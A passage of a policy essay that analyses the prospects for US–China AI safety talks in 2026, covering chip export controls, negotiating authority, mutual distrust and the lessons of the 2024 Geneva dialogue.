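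Cai's first two conditions are compatible with most of what the Americans want, and the second mentions red lines in nuclear command. Openness is harder to satisfy, because each additional country slows the negotiation of a promise. Chinese experts also differ on how much openness matters at the start. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argued the same week that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules.

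Events could show which of these four approaches is most realistic.

| Approach | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Triolo's crisis mechanism | The governments agree in writing on what a serious incident is, then use the definition when one happens |
| McGuire's talks under pressure | Beijing accepts limits that it had refused before controls tightened |
| MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange | Companies in one country adopt a safety test that their government learned about from the other |
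| Cai's conditions | Beijing accepts a duty that binds both sides after rejecting a one-sided version |

There is little of this so far. Events in November give McGuire's theory only weak support. Washington tightened chip controls three days before Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, to limit autonomous military AI, but the new rule had not had time to affect anyone, and China had been calling for human control of weapons for years.

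A small poll offers some support for modest expectations. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from Track II or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll is too small to settle the matter, and most of the 13 respondents were Kimmel's own contacts. The former officials may also be basing their ratings on a Chinese government that had not yet seen Mythos.

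### What each side fears

Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". If the leading country proposes a halt and both comply, the other loses its chance to catch up. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, mentioned in a Beijing conference room that Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis, a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

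Some American arguments for talks would strengthen this suspicion. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is heading. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that might send someone less well informed to the next meeting, to limit what Washington could learn.

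Safety proposals from American companies can have the same effect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for developers to pace their work if models advance faster than safeguards, but he also wants to block chip sales to China. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to judge such a proposal by its effects on competition as well as its safety benefits.

American officials see their country's lead in AI as protection and fear giving it up. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. Officials also remember past negotiations, in which the Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing arguing that it is behind and winning easier terms, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Washington later came to believe that those terms had hurt American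 companies.

The two countries may not be pursuing the same goal in AI. Sullivan thinks Beijing cares less than American companies do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, and more about putting existing AI to work in factories and services. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts this, pointing out that the heads of Chinese laboratories complain openly about lacking the computing power to keep up. Beijing would give up little by limiting the most advanced models if Sullivan is right, but would be abandoning something it still hopes to build if Remler is. Xiao notes that the leaders of DeepSeek and Z.ai have both recently begun to discuss AGI in public, which tends to support Remler's view.

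### Would a wider gap help?

Estimates of how far China trails depend on what is compared, and on who is speaking.

| What is compared | Estimated Chinese lag | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| AI overall | Eight months | McGuire, before the May summit |
| AI overall | A year or more | Trump, in September |
| Cyber abilities of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 | About four months | American government testers |
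| Chip technology | Several years | Bessent, in November |

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Chinese developers have therefore relied on foreign chips, efficient methods and, according to the US government, distilling American models.

McGuire argues that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, which would make agreement easier. Beijing would then want limits on American models badly enough to negotiate, and would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect any cheating.

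Widening the American lead from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, even if Chinese progress stopped completely. The lead is measured here by how long ago American models were as good as China's are now, so it can grow by at most one month each month. McGuire also estimates that models double in capability every four months, so American models would be nearly six times as capable by then. Negotiators would have to manage the most dangerous period without the leverage he wants.

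A wider gap could also make cheating more attractive. In the earlier example, a government gained 10 from cheating and lost 40 if caught, so the chance of being caught had to exceed 25% to deter cheating. If a longer American lead made the response more frightening and raised the total loss to 50, the required chance would fall to 20%. But a country further behind may also have more to gain from catching up secretly. If that gain rose from 10 to 20 while the loss stayed at 50, the required chance would be 40%. McGuire's plan helps only if China's fear of punishment grows proportionally faster than the temptation to cheat.

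In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two countries agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers. This suggests that unequal rivals can agree on communication and some restraint, but that limits on the main weapons are easier to agree on when the rivals are near parity. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, agreements end sooner when the rivals are evenly matched.

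The gap between the two countries matters much less for a promise not to attack hospitals, because keeping that promise would not change it.

### Chips and minerals

McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about much else, but they all reject trading chips for promises on safety, as does Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Sheehan argues that making AI safe requires continual effort, and that a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly.

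Beijing has less reason to keep the subjects apart, because access to chips is what it most wants from Washington. The United States has also sent confusing signals. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the May summit that chip controls had not been a major topic. Trump said the next day that they "didn't come up", then that they "did come up" and that "something could happen". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably have concluded that Washington was willing to bargain over chip controls.

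The dispute got worse on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department published a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Existing centres have 90 days to get approval. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diversion, but exempts many shipments to American companies there (NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*).

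Rented chips matter a great deal to China. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) also describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals. Each side now accuses the other of breaking the bargain.

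China's commerce ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China had already retaliated against earlier American restrictions on 5 August, when it tightened controls on drone parts sold to the United States, banned dealings with several American organisations, and opened a security investigation into imported office printers (Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026)). It could also withhold minerals, as its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January.

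The leaders discussed AI despite the chip rule. Xi met Trump at the airport two days after it came out, a courtesy that broke almost five decades of precedent, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, attributes the warmth to self-interest, saying Beijing sees Trump as its best chance of preventing further controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Beijing would have less reason to be patient if Trump stopped restraining the hawks.

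The two governments have also made AI and trade harder to separate by assigning both to the same people. Bessent and He Lifeng led the September round on AI, and officials prepared the November round within the trade consultations, UDN reported. Bessent's department also helped direct the chip rule. This arrangement gives the AI talks senior backing, but either man could be tempted to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on chips or minerals, or the reverse, while they are negotiating over all three.

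Xiao suggests that the governments avoid new sanctions just before a round of dialogue. This would improve the mood, but Washington would worry that Beijing could delay sanctions by scheduling meetings. If the two sides met every three months and froze sanctions for four weeks before each meeting, the freeze would cover almost a third of the year. A promise not to suspend the incident channel over a trade dispute would constrain both governments less. Each could still impose whatever restrictions it liked, and the people handling warnings would keep working.

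### Safety measures that look hostile

The June order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing Claude Fable 5 from the public altogether until the government lifted the controls on it. Washington could defend the order as keeping a powerful hacking tool from adversaries, while Chinese officials could object that it also denied Chinese banks and hospitals a tool for repairing software.

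By July, Mythos topped China's list of grievances, according to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because restricting a model protects only those who have access to it. But a model that finds flaws for Chinese defenders would also find them for Chinese military hackers. Beijing's position has also shifted. In October it proposed banning exports of AI tools that write malicious code, which is hard to reconcile with a demand that Washington share its own.

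Each government also warns its citizens about the other country's AI. Xiao lists American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, as well as American plans for security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

Some of these warnings may be justified, but a government that reports a flaw in a foreign product also helps its own companies sell theirs, so the other government has reason to doubt the report. It could doubt messages sent through the incident channel for the same reason. The reporting government could reduce this doubt by first sending the technical details privately, so that the foreign company could test the claim before losing any customers.

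Ambiguous terms add to the mistrust. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who talks about AI *anquan* may mean preventing accidents, keeping out foreign software, or both. Kimmel makes a similar point about Xi's call in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. If Washington signed a statement containing that phrase, Beijing could later cite it as a reason to replace American products. A text that named particular acts would be harder to use in this way.

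### What went wrong in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team in May 2024. The team's technical experts explained which dangers they thought the two countries shared. The Chinese diplomats treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and complained about chip controls.

Americans have since explained this in different ways. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between experts and diplomats. McGuire thinks Beijing wanted American technology and used the meeting to ask for it. Sullivan believes Chinese officials sincerely found the most extreme risks abstract, because they expected to use AI in more ordinary ways.

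Sullivan's explanation fits 2024 better than today. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said the lab's results resemble his company's, according to Singer. Chinese diplomats would now find it harder to call the subject theoretical. McGuire's explanation would look much stronger if Beijing sent engineers to the next round of talks and they also spent it talking about chips.

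The bad first meeting in Geneva did not prevent the leaders from making the Lima statement on nuclear weapons six months later, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". aisafetychina credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the statement, though the leaders might have made such a simple statement anyway.

The 2026 talks began with more senior people. Beforehand, China was rumoured to be sending Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's small top leadership group. Triolo said such rank helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". He Lifeng and Bessent have the rank, but neither is an AI expert.

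Companies and universities know the most about frontier models, but only governments can make commitments, a problem Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Singer wants Washington to involve American developers in the preparations, while remembering that they have their own interests. Kimmel suggests asking the public for comments, as Washington did for its new US–China Board of Trade.

### Who can make a promise

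Several Chinese agencies regulate AI, and Triolo and Sacks said on Sinica that it was unclear which was in charge of AI safety. It might be the internet regulator, the state planning agency or a new body. In September, Xiao noted that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue, which left the Americans to propose most of it.

The five proposed red lines cover far more than any one of these agencies controls. He Lifeng could discuss incidents involving Chinese companies, but he does not command the army or the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers a red line would have to restrain. Xi has authority over all of them. That may be why the few understandings so far have come from leaders' meetings. It also means Chinese negotiators can settle little by themselves.

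Washington has a similar problem. Treasury Secretary Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but his department controls neither the military's cyber forces nor the export blacklist.

The limits of Bessent's authority became public on 13 November, when he complained on CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of passing Nvidia chips to China, on an export control list. The Commerce Department had not done it. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before, after news of his affair with a former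 Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation.

Three days later, Commerce issued the rule on rented chips at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, reported that Washington had added Megaspeed to the blacklist.

This matters for red lines because someone has to carry out the threats behind them. Bessent warned in July that Chinese firms could go on the Entity List for distilling American models, but another department runs that list. Beijing has seen that department resist the Treasury for months and give way only during a scandal. A Chinese official deciding whether to cross a red line might therefore expect a slow response, or none.

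American policy has also been inconsistent. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to figures from a House committee. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. An approval does not always lead to a sale, and Nvidia has since stopped the shipments (WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

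Chinese observers follow these quarrels closely. Chen Hong, of East China Normal University, attributed the November rule to political pressure and "departmental power struggles" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Garcia Herrero advises Xi's team to negotiate with the "friendly pockets" of the administration. Beijing could do the same over AI, waiting for a more accommodating American official rather than accepting the terms on offer. Bessent plays down the split, saying everyone is committed to following Trump's instructions.

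### Congress and the president

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for stricter chip controls. Both parties are already investigating how Nvidia's chips reached China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to the Financial Express article *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

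Stricter controls would anger Beijing, but writing them into law could simplify the AI talks. A president cannot easily trade away a restriction that Congress has made mandatory, so Chinese negotiators would have less reason to keep asking for its removal. Washington would also be unable to relax the controls quickly as a reward, which would weaken McGuire's strategy of using pressure to win an agreement.

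Some Democrats want limits on American companies as well. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Beijing might take a pause as proof that American concern about safety is sincere. It might also use the time to catch up, and Washington would have given away a concession it could have traded for one from China.

Congress also affects the form of an agreement. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is hard to imagine for a deal with China on AI. A joint statement like the one from Lima needs no vote, but the next president can ignore it.

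Trump has spoken both for and against limits on AI. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then added that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He told NBC the same week that some minimal limits would be good. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

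These remarks are consistent if Trump objects mainly to an international body with power over American companies. He could then still accept a promise between the two presidents about how their governments behave. But China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The two leaders could make a promise to each other and then let China present it at the UN, without giving the UN power to enforce it.

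A promise of this kind would depend heavily on the two men who made it. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would never have a problem while both were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and the channel Biden opened in Geneva did not continue past the last change of president. Godek and Elmgren find that American and Chinese officials have kept dialogues going when they met regularly, kept the subject narrow and saw some practical use in the talks. So far the two governments have publicly confirmed only one session of the AI dialogue.
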